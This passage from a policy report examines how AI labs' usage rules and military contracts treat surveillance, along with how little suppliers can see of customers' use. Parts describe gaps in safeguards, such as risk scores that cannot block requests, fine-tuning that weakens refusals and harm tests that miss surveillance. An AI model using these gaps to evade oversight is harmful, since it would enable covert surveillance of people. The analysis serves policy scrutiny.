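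The result of a test that measures how much a model lowers the cost of surveillance would depend heavily on the baseline. Almost any current model would make surveillance look dramatically cheaper compared with the tools of 2021, but hardly any release would do so compared with what was on sale the day before. If labs used the later baseline, each could truthfully report that its own model made little difference, while all the releases together cut the cost seventyfold. Google DeepMind already allows for this kind of reasoning about misuse, since it considers the risk added by its own release likely to be low if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. A lab that measured the cost of surveillance would do better to publish both comparisons.

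A lab couldn't learn from either comparison who will use the model, or for what. Even the cost depends partly on the user's intentions, since most of the 3 cents pays for people to check for the model's mistakes. An agency that doesn't mind punishing the wrong people can skip the checking and pay about 1 cent.

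## What do the prohibitions count as surveillance?

A bank's fraud department and a spy agency may want the same list of who said what to whom, so a company that forbids surveillance has to define what it is forbidding. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google mostly forbid monitoring people without their consent, while Meta forbids it only where the law requires consent. In their contracts with the US military, OpenAI and Google have moved closer to Meta's approach, with limits that protect far fewer people.

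### Early policies

Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, collected the usage policies of 30 developers and sorted their contents into 127 kinds of prohibited use. As of April 2024, only seven of the policies explicitly prohibited surveillance, while 26 prohibited misinformation and 26 prohibited harassment. The developers that mentioned surveillance meant different things by it. AI2, a research institute, singled out "military surveillance", while Google prohibited tracking or monitoring people without their consent.

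The count probably understates the labs' caution, because Klyman recorded a category only where a policy used nearly identical language. Twenty-one policies restricted violations of privacy, and all 30 prohibited illegal content. So most labs had ruled out illegal spying in general terms, but few had prohibited spying that a government has made legal for itself.

### The policies now

The larger companies' policies have since become more specific, though not uniformly.

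| Company | What customers may not do | What can make it acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Track a person's location, movements, communications, online activity or associations | The person's consent; a tailored government contract |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Monitor or profile people using their private information | The person's authorisation; OpenAI's approval, for police, intelligence and national security work |
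| Microsoft, April 2025 | Track or watch someone unlawfully; watch someone on an ongoing basis | For ongoing surveillance, the person's valid consent |
| Google, December 2024 | Generate content that tracks or monitors people | Consent; substantial public benefits that outweigh the harm |
| Meta, for Llama 3 | Collect or infer private information about people | Having the rights and consents that the law requires; a case-by-case exception |

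None of these rules depends on nationality or requires the surveillance to be on a mass scale. A man who uses a model to track his former wife breaks Anthropic's rule, and so does a ministry that uses one to track a whole city.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has the broadest wording. It covers tracking "through analysis of previously collected data", which is the part of surveillance that language models do. Anthropic also forbids customers to use its models to improve other people's surveillance tools or to suggest whom the police should investigate. It exempts journalism and aggregated or anonymised analysis, unless they are used for a prohibited purpose. The current version took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API usage policy*. Older versions contained exceptions for police back-office tools and analytical software. Anthropic removed that language because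 it sometimes confused readers, and said in its *Usage policy update* that the change did not affect what customers could do.

Microsoft forbids "ongoing surveillance" and "persistent tracking" without consent. The agency with a million daily calls would break this rule by processing each day's recordings as they arrived. It is less clear whether running one new query on last year's archive would also break it. Microsoft is stricter about face recognition and bars US state and local police from using its AI services for it, even with consent.

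Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) has the shortest and loosest rule. It prohibits "generating or distributing content" that tracks or monitors people without their consent, but a summary of a phone call doesn't track anyone by itself. Google can also make exceptions where the public benefit is large enough, and most police forces would argue that their uses qualify.

Meta's *Use Policy* for Llama 3, a model with downloadable weights, forbids customers to collect or infer private information "without rights and consents required by applicable laws". A security ministry could comply by pointing to a statute that lets it read everyone's messages. Meta also invites government agencies to ask for exceptions. According to terms reproduced by ConductAtlas, a separate acceptable use policy covers Meta's newer models, which customers use through an API.

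OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) combine a consent rule with a few flat prohibitions, such as one on real-time biometric identification in public spaces. Police, intelligence and national security customers need OpenAI's approval, so for them, what counts as surveillance depends on how OpenAI judges each request.

### Who the government versions protect

In July 2026, OpenAI published principles for judging those requests. It won't support "mass domestic surveillance", which it describes as "unauthorized or unconstrained collection, analysis, or monitoring" by a government of its own population or of other people within its jurisdiction. Including "analysis" closes a large gap, and a foreign student in Ohio gets the same protection as a citizen. But the definition doesn't cover people abroad, or programmes that have both legal authority and some limits, and it gives no number or proportion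 of people that would make surveillance "mass".

Anthropic's position similarly narrows when the customer is a government. Its policy allows contracts that tailor the restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal powers. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic's models for all lawful uses, and in March 2026 Anthropic sued after the Pentagon designated its products a "supply chain risk". In its complaint, Anthropic described the limit it was defending as one on "surveillance of Americans en masse". This is a much smaller promise than the rule for ordinary customers, who may not track anyone in any country without consent, and it applies to the customers with the greatest power to spy.

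The difference is defensible because democracies collect foreign intelligence, and a lab's consumer policy would require their spy agencies to get permission from the people they target. Still, someone in Lagos or Berlin who reads the public policy could easily overestimate how well it protects them.

### OpenAI's contract, word by word

OpenAI announced its agreement with the Pentagon on February 27, 2026. According to the excerpts in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the military may use the system for "all lawful purposes" but not for "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information". In surveillance law, US persons are citizens, permanent residents and certain US organisations.

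The word "unconstrained" makes the clause very weak, because nearly every official programme has a constraint, such as a limit on how long analysts may keep records or a requirement that a supervisor sign a form. Other laws named in the contract would block some programmes that the clause allows, but the clause adds little to those laws.

Critics objected to the original deal, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that it had been "opportunistic and sloppy", as EFF reports. On March 2 the company announced a new clause. It bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system to carry out "domestic surveillance", and it protects "U.S. persons and nationals". A second sentence records the Pentagon's understanding that this prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including with purchased personal information.

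This is a real improvement. The word "mass" is absent, so deliberately following one American would break the rule, and so would doing it with purchased data. Several qualifiers remain:

- "Intentionally" and "deliberate" leave room for what intelligence agencies call incidental collection, in which they gather Americans' messages while aiming at a foreigner. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* recalls that in 2013 a senator asked James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, whether the National Security Agency (NSA) collected data on millions of Americans. He answered "No, sir" and then "Not wittingly". Documents leaked by Edward Snowden soon showed that it did so routinely.
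- "Consistent with applicable laws", which opens the clause, could mean that the ban comes on top of the law or that it goes no further than the law. On the second reading it adds nothing, since governments generally maintain that their programmes are legal.
- "Surveillance" has no definition in the published excerpts. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the Pentagon would apply the word to dossiers that a language model compiled from federal and commercial databases. (He co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds.) The reference to purchased information answers half of his objection. A dossier built from the government's own tax, travel and benefits records is still a doubtful case.
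- "U.S. persons and nationals" excludes tourists, foreign students and people in the country illegally.

OpenAI argues that the contract refers to surveillance laws as they stand today, so a later government could not loosen the limits by changing those laws. Outsiders could not check this at the time of The Intercept's report, because OpenAI had published only excerpts. The company later wrote, in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), that its July principles also apply to its work for the Pentagon. If so, OpenAI's own policy protects foreign students, though the contract language it has released does not.

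### Google's "should not"

Google's clause is weaker still, if the press has quoted it correctly. eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'* (2026) relays a report by The Information that quotes the contract. Under the quoted clause, Google's system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" either of two purposes: mass surveillance inside the United States and autonomous weapons. The clause then ends with the words "without appropriate human oversight and control".

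Contract lawyers normally write "shall not" to forbid something. "Should not" reads more like advice, and "not intended for" only describes what the parties had in mind. It is also unclear whether the reference to human oversight applies only to weapons or to surveillance as well. If it applies to both, the Pentagon could run a mass surveillance programme as long as officers supervised it. The agency in the earlier example already employs people to check the calls that its model flags, so it might meet that condition without changing anything.

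The contract reportedly also gives Google no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions. A Google spokesperson's description of the company's commitment has the same ambiguity about oversight.

### What the government can buy

A promise to allow "all lawful uses" rules out mass surveillance only as far as the law does. In the United States, much depends on how the government gets its data. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that the Fourth Amendment generally requires police to get a warrant before obtaining a person's past location records from a phone company. But phone apps also collect location data, and data brokers sell it. An agency that buys this data isn't forcing anyone to hand it over, and government lawyers have concluded that it doesn't need a warrant.

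Buying commercial data is an established practice at the Pentagon. Its Defense Intelligence Agency bought access to Americans' location data, and the Pentagon told Senator Ron Wyden that the agency's lawyers had approved the purchase. A declassified 2022 report from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence also describes government purchases of commercial data, including by the Defense Department. Yet when asked whether OpenAI's contract would let the Pentagon analyse such data at scale, Katrina Mulligan, the company's head of national security partnerships, replied that the Pentagon "has no legal authority to do this". The Intercept, which reports the exchange, rightly calls that false, at least on the Pentagon's own view of the law.

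Anthropic argued that the law had fallen behind AI. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a statement quoted by techyes that AI can turn scattered and individually harmless data into "a comprehensive picture of any person's life", automatically and on a massive scale. An analyst learns little from a broker's file showing that a phone spent an hour at a clinic until somebody combines it with the owner's purchases, browsing and friendships. The law still permits buying such files, even though combining them with other records has become easy.

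According to OpenAI, the Pentagon replied that mass domestic surveillance is already illegal and that it had no plans to use AI for it. That would settle the dispute only if "mass surveillance" included buying and analysing Americans' data in bulk, and the Pentagon has treated such purchases as legal. Both sides could therefore be sincere but mean different things by the term. OpenAI now says it supports legislation on domestic surveillance, which suggests it doesn't think existing law is enough either.

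### Does Anthropic's line need refining?

In *The Situation*, a column in the legal publication Lawfare, Wittes (2026) supported Anthropic's lawsuit but thought its prohibition on mass surveillance was badly drawn. He pointed out that "mass surveillance" is not a term in American surveillance law. It covers legal practices, such as using cameras to compare everyone who approaches the Pentagon with pictures of known terrorists, as well as practices that would be wildly illegal, such as intercepting Americans' communications in bulk without warrants.

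Wittes considered basing the ban on existing law. Forbidding only unlawful surveillance would give the Pentagon what it had asked for. Allowing only the interception programmes that Congress has specifically approved would be more coherent, but it would miss satellite images, purchase records and DNA databases, because the statutes behind those programmes mostly concern communications. He instead proposed that Anthropic ban the covert collection of bulk data on Americans without a warrant or other legal process, whatever the kind of data and even if the collection is legal. He would not ban analysis, because he argued that doing so could rule out studies of vaccination records, or a map of where Americans live in an area that the military is thinking of bombing.

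Wittes is right that the line was unclear, and right to extend it beyond communications. But exempting analysis would remove most of the promise's value. Once an agency has bought a location database, it would use the model to analyse the data, and Wittes's definition would allow that. Distinguishing analysis that follows identifiable people from analysis that produces totals would better address his worry about vaccination records. Anthropic's current public policy does roughly this by exempting aggregated and anonymised data, and the company could write the same distinction into a government contract.

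### Five cases

The table applies the companies' published policies to five uses, before any special contract. Some of these readings are debatable.

| Use | Anthropic | OpenAI | Microsoft | Google | Meta (Llama 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bank's fraud team monitors accounts | Allowed if customers agreed | Probably allowed if customers authorised it | Allowed with valid consent | Allowed with consent | Allowed if lawful |
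| Police search a seized phone under a warrant | Forbidden | Needs approval | Probably allowed, with limits on face recognition | Unclear | Allowed |
| An agency summarises individuals' movements from bought location data | Forbidden | Needs approval | Forbidden without valid consent | Forbidden unless the public benefit is large enough | Allowed if lawful |
| An employer reads staff chat | Allowed if staff agreed | Allowed if staff authorised it | Allowed with valid consent | Allowed with consent | Allowed if lawful |
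| An army translates intercepted foreign calls | Forbidden | Needs approval | Probably forbidden if it follows individuals | Forbidden unless the public benefit is large enough | Allowed if lawful |

Anthropic names fraud detection as an example of tracking that people have agreed to. The account holder did agree, at least by accepting the bank's terms, but the fraud team's software also examines payments from people who may bank elsewhere and have agreed to nothing. A strict reading of the consent rule would make ordinary fraud detection very difficult, and presumably no lab intends that.

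Theเคส of the seized phone is a problem for rules that rely on consent alone. A kidnapping suspect won't agree to a search, so Anthropic's rule treats detectives with a judge's warrant much like a secret police force. Meta's rule has the opposite fault, since it permits searches by the secret police if they are legal in that country. A better rule would depend on whether somebody independent had authorised the search. Another part of Microsoft's code has a version of this, letting police and government bodies infer sensitive information about people if they are subject to judicial oversight in a country with "a fair and independent judiciary".

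For the bought location data, the military contracts matter more than the public policies. An analyst who sets out to follow named Americans would break OpenAI's March clause, but one who studies visitors to a foreign embassy and also tracks some Americans could say that the tracking wasn't deliberate. Under Google's reported wording, either analyst could argue that tracking a few dozen people isn't mass surveillance, or that an officer was overseeing the work. The phones' owners may have tapped "allow" in a weather app, but it is hard to call that valid consent to military analysis.

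Consent is also a poor safeguard at work, because employees who refuse to sign may lose their jobs. The labs' rules add some protection, but they don't stop an employer with signed consent forms from having a model read every message. Anthropic requires employers to have a qualified person review any AI recommendation about a worker's performance or behaviour before acting on it, and to tell the worker that AI was involved. OpenAI bars customers from inferring emotions in the workplace except for medical or safety reasons. Microsoft bars inferring emotional states from features such as facial expressions and speech patterns.

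The government contracts largely reverse the public rules for the army's intercepts, because the contracts' surveillance limits protect people at home and the callers are abroad. OpenAI's remaining restriction depends on which part of the government is listening. OpenAI says the Pentagon has affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, won't use the service without a new agreement. Fortune's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) reports that an OpenAI researcher said Mulligan had told him the contract excludes work under Title 50, the part of US law that generally governs covert intelligence gathering. Military operations come under other provisions. So if an army unit and the NSA each asked the same model to translate the same intercepted call, OpenAI's agreement would cover only the army's request.

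## What can a supplier see of its customers' use?

A supplier often can't see enough to tell whether a customer has broken its rules. To apply OpenAI's contract to the intercepted call, somebody at OpenAI would have to know that its model had translated the call, and whether an army unit or the NSA had requested the translation. To apply a consent rule, somebody would have to know what the caller had agreed to.

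A supplier can learn about a customer from content, meaning the transcripts, photographs and instructions the customer sends. It can also learn from business information, such as the name on the contract, the size of the bill, and what the customer's staff have told the supplier's engineers and salespeople. A supplier that reads only content may see an ordinary request to summarise a phone call, while one that looks only at business information may know that its customer is a spy agency but not what the agency is asking for.

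### Six ways to reach the same model

How much a lab learns depends mainly on whose computers run the model and who sold the customer access. The table shows the usual arrangements, but individual contracts differ.

| Route | Who can see the requests | Who holds the user's contract | Who can cut off access |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's own app | The lab | The lab | The lab |
| The lab's API | The lab, which usually keeps requests for a limited time | The lab | The lab |
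| API with nothing stored | The lab's software, only while it handles the request | The lab | The lab |
| Cloud reseller | The cloud company's systems; the lab only if the two companies arrange it | The cloud company | The cloud company |
| A contractor's product built on the model | The contractor, and whoever runs the model for it | The contractor | The contractor; the lab can usually cut off only the contractor as a whole |
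| Air-gapped network | The customer, and any contractor that runs the network | The lab or a contractor | The customer |

In its own app, the lab runs both the model and the software around it, so it has the whole conversation and the user's account details. Through an API, it gets only what the customer's software sends. It doesn't see where the material came from or what happens to the answer, though these are what make the agency's million daily calls surveillance.

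The agency's bill for reading the transcripts, about $105 a day, wouldn't reveal the surveillance either, because a medium-sized company could easily spend as much on sorting customer emails. A million requests a day would be more noticeable, if someone at the lab checked request counts.

Some customers, such as hospitals and banks, don't want a lab to keep their patients' or clients' records, so labs also sell API access under which they store no content. The lab's computers still have to process each request, and a classifier (a program that sorts requests into permitted and suspect) can check it then. But if a newspaper later reported that the customer was a front for a secret police force, the lab could search its invoices and emails but not the requests. It would also find it harder to spot a suspicious pattern across thousands of requests, unless it had kept counts or scores from the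 automatic checks.

When a lab sells its model through a cloud reseller, it may receive little more than usage totals and its share of the money. But the model still behaves as the lab trained it to. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, used the ordinary commercial version of Anthropic's model, Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic worked with outside partners and the government to fix the refusals, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in the company's lawsuit against the Pentagon.

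A contractor's product puts another company between the lab and the user. The lab behind DHS's tip summaries probably sees requests from Palantir's software, if it sees anything. Contract terms can also pass through a contractor. The court describes a usage policy that the Pentagon's platform partners agreed to, and a Pentagon memo refers to the terms of Anthropic's contract with "our Prime contractor". If an officer broke those terms, the contractor would be best placed to notice, but it would risk losing its customer by complaining. If the lab found out, it might have to either tolerate the breach or cut off everyone who uses the contractor's product.

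The court also mentions contractors' products that were merely "created using Anthropic's technology". If a contractor asks a model to write the code that connects a phone tap to a database, the lab may see the programming requests, but the finished software can run for years without sending the lab anything.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft's dealings with the Israeli military show how a supplier can fail to notice surveillance even when it runs the computers. The military mostly used Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, which stores data and runs software for customers, but it also bought AI services, including translation. According to *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war* (Biesecker, Burke and Mednick, 2025), the Associated Press had reported early in 2025 that the military was using Azure to transcribe, translate and process material from mass surveillance.

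In May 2025, after employees and the public raised concerns, Microsoft (2025) published the conclusions of an internal review and of further fact-finding by an outside firm. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. They found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken the terms of service.

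This finding was weak because, as the statement also explained, Microsoft couldn't see what customers did with its software on their own servers or what the Israeli government did in clouds run by other companies, and the reviews covered neither. Biesecker and colleagues add that Microsoft wouldn't tell them whether it or the outside firm had contacted the Israeli military during the inquiry.

Microsoft also said that it had not created or supplied surveillance software for the ministry, and that militaries usually write such software themselves or get it from defence companies. If so, Microsoft had kept a design promise, but the ministry could still have broken the use promise in Microsoft's terms of service.

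On August 6, 2025, the Guardian, working with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's rough equivalent of the NSA, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* is based on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 sources from the company and Israeli intelligence.

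Before the project, Unit 8200's own servers had room for the calls of tens of thousands of people it considered suspects, and Azure let it keep the calls of millions. Sources described the goal as storing "a million calls an hour", 24 times the traffic of the imaginary agency in this report. By July 2025, the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands, equivalent to roughly 200 million hours of audio. Dozens of army units had bought cloud services from Microsoft, and the documents don't show how much of this data belonged to Unit 8200.

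Microsoft and the reporters' sources disagree about what the company knew. The sources say that Microsoft engineers, some of whom had served in Unit 8200, worked with the unit every day to design a separate, customised area of Azure. One intelligence source said that the unit didn't formally tell Microsoft's Israeli executives what the project was for, but "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out", because the unit had told them it was running out of space for audio files. A Microsoft spokesperson replied that the company had never been aware of any surveillance of civilians or collection of their calls using its services. The spokesperson said that the company's work with the unit was about cybersecurity, and that it offered similar protections to banks and retailers.

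The Israeli military went further and said that Microsoft was not working with it on any data storage or processing. That statement is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft found next.

### What the second review found

On August 15, Microsoft announced it had hired the law firm Covington & Burling to look into the Guardian's allegations, with help from a technical consultancy. On September 25, Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the story, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions.

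The investigators had worked from Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and nobody had opened the ministry's files. Smith thanked the Guardian because its reporting drew on people outside Microsoft with "information we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

Microsoft could probably have opened the recordings, unless Unit 8200 had encrypted them with keys that only it held, but it had promised its customers that it wouldn't. "Could not access" therefore makes this sound more like a technical limit than it was. The promise also doesn't fully explain why the first review missed the problem. Much of the evidence that persuaded Microsoft in September came from its own business records, and a good deal of it must already have existed in May. The May reviewers were looking mainly for harm to people in Gaza, and the second set of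 investigators had much more precise allegations to check, but Microsoft still needed the Guardian's reporting to identify which of its own records mattered.

Human Rights Watch (2025) argues that Microsoft had ample reason to look harder much earlier, because the United Nations, journalists and human rights groups had reported for years on the occupation and the risk of technology companies contributing to abuses. This criticism is strong because Microsoft could have acted on those reports without reading anybody's files. A supplier that can't see what a customer is doing can still read the news about that customer and ask more questions before selling to them.

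Storage records were useful here partly because audio takes up a lot of space. At 150 words a minute, 200 million hours of calls would be perhaps 20 terabytes of text, which fits on one large hard drive. Had the unit transcribed the calls on its own machines and sent Microsoft only the transcripts, the storage bill would have been unremarkable. Even a large bill couldn't show that the files were calls, since drone footage also takes up a lot of space. The business records that exposed this project, with the Guardian's help, would therefore be much less useful against an agency that only wanted a language model to read its transcripts.

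### Whose privacy?

Smith presented the ban on mass surveillance and the refusal to open customers' files as principles that both came from Microsoft's commitment to privacy, but in this case they conflicted. The files belonged to the ministry, so Microsoft's promise protected the ministry's privacy. The conversations in them belonged to Palestinians, who had no contract with Microsoft and had been promised nothing. A cloud company becomes less able to help people being spied on as it more strictly respects the privacy of the customer spying on them.

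This doesn't mean Microsoft should have listened to the calls. A company that searched its customers' files whenever a newspaper made an allegation would itself be dangerous, and law firms, hospitals and newspapers would have good reason to leave. To prove that Palestinians' private calls had been wrongly recorded, Microsoft's investigators would also have had to listen to them, invading the callers' privacy again.

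Microsoft partly got around this by giving the ministry an opportunity to show that its use of the disabled services had complied with the terms, according to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. A supplier that does this has to suspect something first, but it needs only enough evidence to justify the question, and it can treat an unconvincing answer as a reason to stop selling.

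The summary, which Microsoft published in 2026 as its final report on the matter, lists five follow-up measures:

- better human rights checks before it signs national security contracts;
- a review of how it manages employees' security clearances in certain countries outside the United States;
- periodic reviews of its usage and national security policies, and of how they apply when a project or a political situation changes;
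- more guidance for employees on what customers may do with its products;
- a channel through which employees can report concerns, anonymously if they wish.

These measures are meant to help Microsoft choose customers more carefully and make better use of what its staff already know, which is sensible given where the September evidence came from. None of them lets Microsoft see more of what customers do. The review of clearances may matter more than it sounds, because an employee with a foreign government's clearance can be the person at Microsoft who best understands a project and also the one least free to tell head office about it.

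Cutting off the services seems to have done limited damage to the surveillance. *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) reports that Israeli officials told local media that the unit had expected the decision and backed up its data, and that the military's operational capabilities were not harmed. The officials had an obvious interest in saying so. But Microsoft's summary also mentions press reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competing cloud platform, and +972 Magazine had already found that the army kept some of its data with Amazon.

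Berger nevertheless sees the episode as evidence that technology companies now have "kill switches" for state surveillance programmes, and that these may be a useful check where courts and internal watchdogs tend to defer to the security services. He also sees a drawback: security agencies may stop relying on private companies, particularly foreign ones, if those companies start cutting them off. An agency worried about this could still buy the technology but insist on running it where the supplier can neither monitor nor interfere with its use.

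### Claude on classified networks

The US military already has such an arrangement for its classified work. Amodei (2026) says in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. Since March 2025, the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through platforms run by Anthropic's partners.

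In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in April in one of its two lawsuits over the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" designation, Anthropic said it has no continuing access to Claude once the model is supporting military operations through a partner's platform. The company said it can't operate or read any monitoring systems attached to the model, has no "direct visibility" into how the military uses it, and can't enforce its usage policy. It also has no "kill switch", as Axios' *Anthropic* puts it.

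According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect activity Anthropic considers harmful as it happens, and sometimes intervene. The court says Claude Gov has a much more limited system that gives each request a risk score but can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores. If an analyst asked for something blatantly harmful, the system might well record a high score, but only the customer or its contractor could read it.

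Anthropic can't update a Claude model after delivery either, as it could with ordinary software. It has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test before the Pentagon decides whether to use it. Microsoft couldn't see inside the ministry's files, but it could read the bills and switch off the service. Anthropic has almost no comparable way to monitor or stop the Pentagon's use of its model.

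Anthropic had a strong incentive to play down its power. The Pentagon had justified the designation largely with a four-page memo warning that the company might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation, which a supplier with no access can't do. But the government had just as strong an incentive to prove Anthropic wrong, and it controlled the systems. It produced no evidence of a back door. By the time of the ruling in August 2026, it had stopped defending the claim, and the court treated this as a concession. That makes Anthropic's account fairly credible, even though the wider dispute continues. In September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing.

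The facts that showed Anthropic couldn't sabotage the military also show that it can't police the military's use of its model. The court calls the usage policy for Pentagon work "a purely contractual limit", so Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance of Americans depends on the Pentagon honoring the contract and on whatever refusals Anthropic trained into the model before handing it over.

### The customer's word and the model's refusals

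A customer's promise has some value because military lawyers read contracts, officers may hesitate to order something their department has agreed not to do, and a whistleblower can point to a broken clause. But a supplier learns little from hearing of no problems. Anthropic reports that Amodei told the Pentagon he knew of no case in which the usage restrictions had obstructed a military operation. The military may never have wanted to do anything the restrictions forbade, or someone may have ignored them, in which case Anthropic would probably not have heard about it.

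Asking questions can also be risky for a supplier. In its memo, the Pentagon complained that Anthropic's leadership had questioned the use of its technology during active military operations. An official later explained that this referred to an Anthropic executive's remark to a company supplying software for such operations. The government's records don't show whether the executive was worried about legality, morality or whether Claude could do the job, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection. Still, the remark became one of the reasons for treating Anthropic as a security risk. Other suppliers may conclude that it is safer not to ask, although talking to contractors is one of the few ways left to learn how their models are used.

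Even Anthropic's offer to make exceptions depended on the customer asking for them. According to the same official, the company said in December 2025 that the Pentagon could call for permission in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. The Pentagon saw this as a demand for a role in operational decisions, but Anthropic had no technical means of stopping an officer who didn't call.

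Trained refusals don't depend on anyone's honesty in the same way, because they are part of the model and go wherever it goes. Anthropic says it can influence the military's use of its models only before deployment, and training refusals is the main way it can do so. But Claude Gov has to be useful to intelligence analysts. Anthropic trained it to handle classified material that the commercial version may refuse, and by January 2026 the usage policy for this work allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence. The government also tests every model on the kinds of task it intends to use it for, so it would probably notice a model that refused too much and could decline to deploy it.

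A model that refused only forbidden spying would have to base its refusals on whose information it was reading. Suppose an analyst asks Claude Gov to summarise 500 intercepted calls, all in English. If the callers are in Lagos, this may be the foreign intelligence work that the policy allows, but if they are in Ohio, it may be part of the mass surveillance that Anthropic prohibits. The model may be unable to distinguish the two requests, and nobody at Anthropic will see the transcripts.

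## What changes when a customer fine-tunes the model or holds its weights?

Anthropic can't see how the Pentagon uses Claude Gov, but it did train the model. Customers can also train a model further. They can pay to do this on a provider's computers, which gives the provider an extra chance to notice surveillance, though the checks that OpenAI and Microsoft describe would probably miss it. If a lab has published the weights, customers can do the training on their own machines, and the lab has no chance to notice surveillance.

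### Fine-tuning as a service

Suppose a customer wants to sort messages by topic. A general-purpose model can do this from written instructions, but its idea of where a complaint ends and a threat begins may not match the customer's. Fine-tuning lets the customer demonstrate the difference. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for developers, describes how this works:

1. The customer prepares examples, each of which pairs a message with the right answer. Ten is the minimum, and OpenAI sees improvements from 50 to 100.
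2. The customer uploads the file and picks a model to start from.
3. OpenAI's computers adjust that model's weights so that its answers resemble the examples. The result is a variant of the original model.
4. OpenAI tests the variant in 13 categories of harm and blocks it if too many answers fail in any of them.
5. The customer's software sends requests to the variant through the API, as it would to any other model.

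Sorting messages is classification, which the guide lists first among good uses. According to OpenAI's *Model optimization*, fine-tuning can also save money, because a small, cheap model can become very good at one task and needs shorter instructions. Shorter instructions would hardly matter to the agency with a million daily calls, which spends about $20 a day on them. Fewer false alarms would matter much more, because the agency's largest cost is paying officers to check flagged calls. The officers also produce a suitable training example each time they decide whether a flagged call was worth their attention.

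A fine-tuned model normally stays with the provider. Microsoft, which sells fine-tuning through its cloud, reserves each fine-tuned model for the customer who trained it but doesn't let customers on its pay-per-use API service download it. A provider that discovers surveillance can therefore still switch that model off.

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, it stopped accepting new customers in May 2026, and existing customers will not be able to train new variants from January 6, 2027. Existing variants will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models. Customers who still want a specialised model will have to use another provider, train an open model, or persuade a lab to make one for them.

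### What the examples reveal

A lab can learn more from a training file than from the same number of ordinary requests, because the file includes the answers the customer wants. Fifty messages labelled "refund", "delivery" and "broken item" plainly come from a shop. Fifty labelled "strike", "sermon" and "travel plans" might worry a reviewer, although a newspaper sorting readers' letters could use similar labels. If the labels are only numbers, which is common in software, the reviewer has to guess the purpose from the messages, which may be everyday remarks about work, church and holidays.

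The automatic checks are designed to catch other harms. OpenAI's 13 categories include hate, propaganda, violence, sexual content and advice on committing crimes, but not surveillance. Two categories cover "sensitive" and "highly sensitive" data that violates OpenAI's policies. These might catch a variant that recites medical records, but a variant that answers "topic 4" produces almost nothing for the test to flag. Microsoft also scans the training data before training starts. Its sample error message lists hate, self-harm and violence as harm types, and a file of intercepted small talk would contain little of these.

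A dedicated surveillance test would hardly help, because the shop's variant would get the same result. A reviewer would learn more by asking the customer where the messages came from, and the provider at least has a natural opportunity to ask when it receives a training file.

Further training can also weaken a model's refusals, as *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found in experiments with 150 fine-tuned versions of two models. Safety scores sometimes differed between versions with the same training data and settings, only because of random numbers used in training, so passing a provider's safety tests once is weaker evidence than it seems. For surveillance, weaker refusals matter mainly for blatant requests, since models have little reason to refuse routine tasks such as sorting messages.

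### Models that a lab adapts for a government

A lab keeps a design promise when customers fine-tune the model themselves through a standard service, but it is much more likely to be breaking that promise if its own staff choose the training data and adjust the model to suit one customer's work. Under the factors Google published in 2018, this work by staff would count as "developing custom solutions", the closest kind of involvement listed.

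Claude Gov is a clear example of a model adapted by its maker. Anthropic announced it on June 5, 2025, The Washington Times (2025) reported. The company's head of public sector called the models "custom-built" in a statement quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025). According to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, the company used government customers' feedback and gave the models the same safety tests as its others. Anthropic lists intelligence analysis among the uses and says the models are better than the commercial versions at understanding intelligence and defence documents, at languages and dialects that matter to national security, and at interpreting cybersecurity data. It also says they "refuse less when engaging with classified information".

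For their ordinary work, analysts need a model that refuses less often with classified material, such as supply plans and repair manuals. But intercepted calls are usually classified too, so the same training could make the model refuse less often with intercepts, unless Anthropic taught it to treat them differently. The announcement doesn't mention any such distinction.

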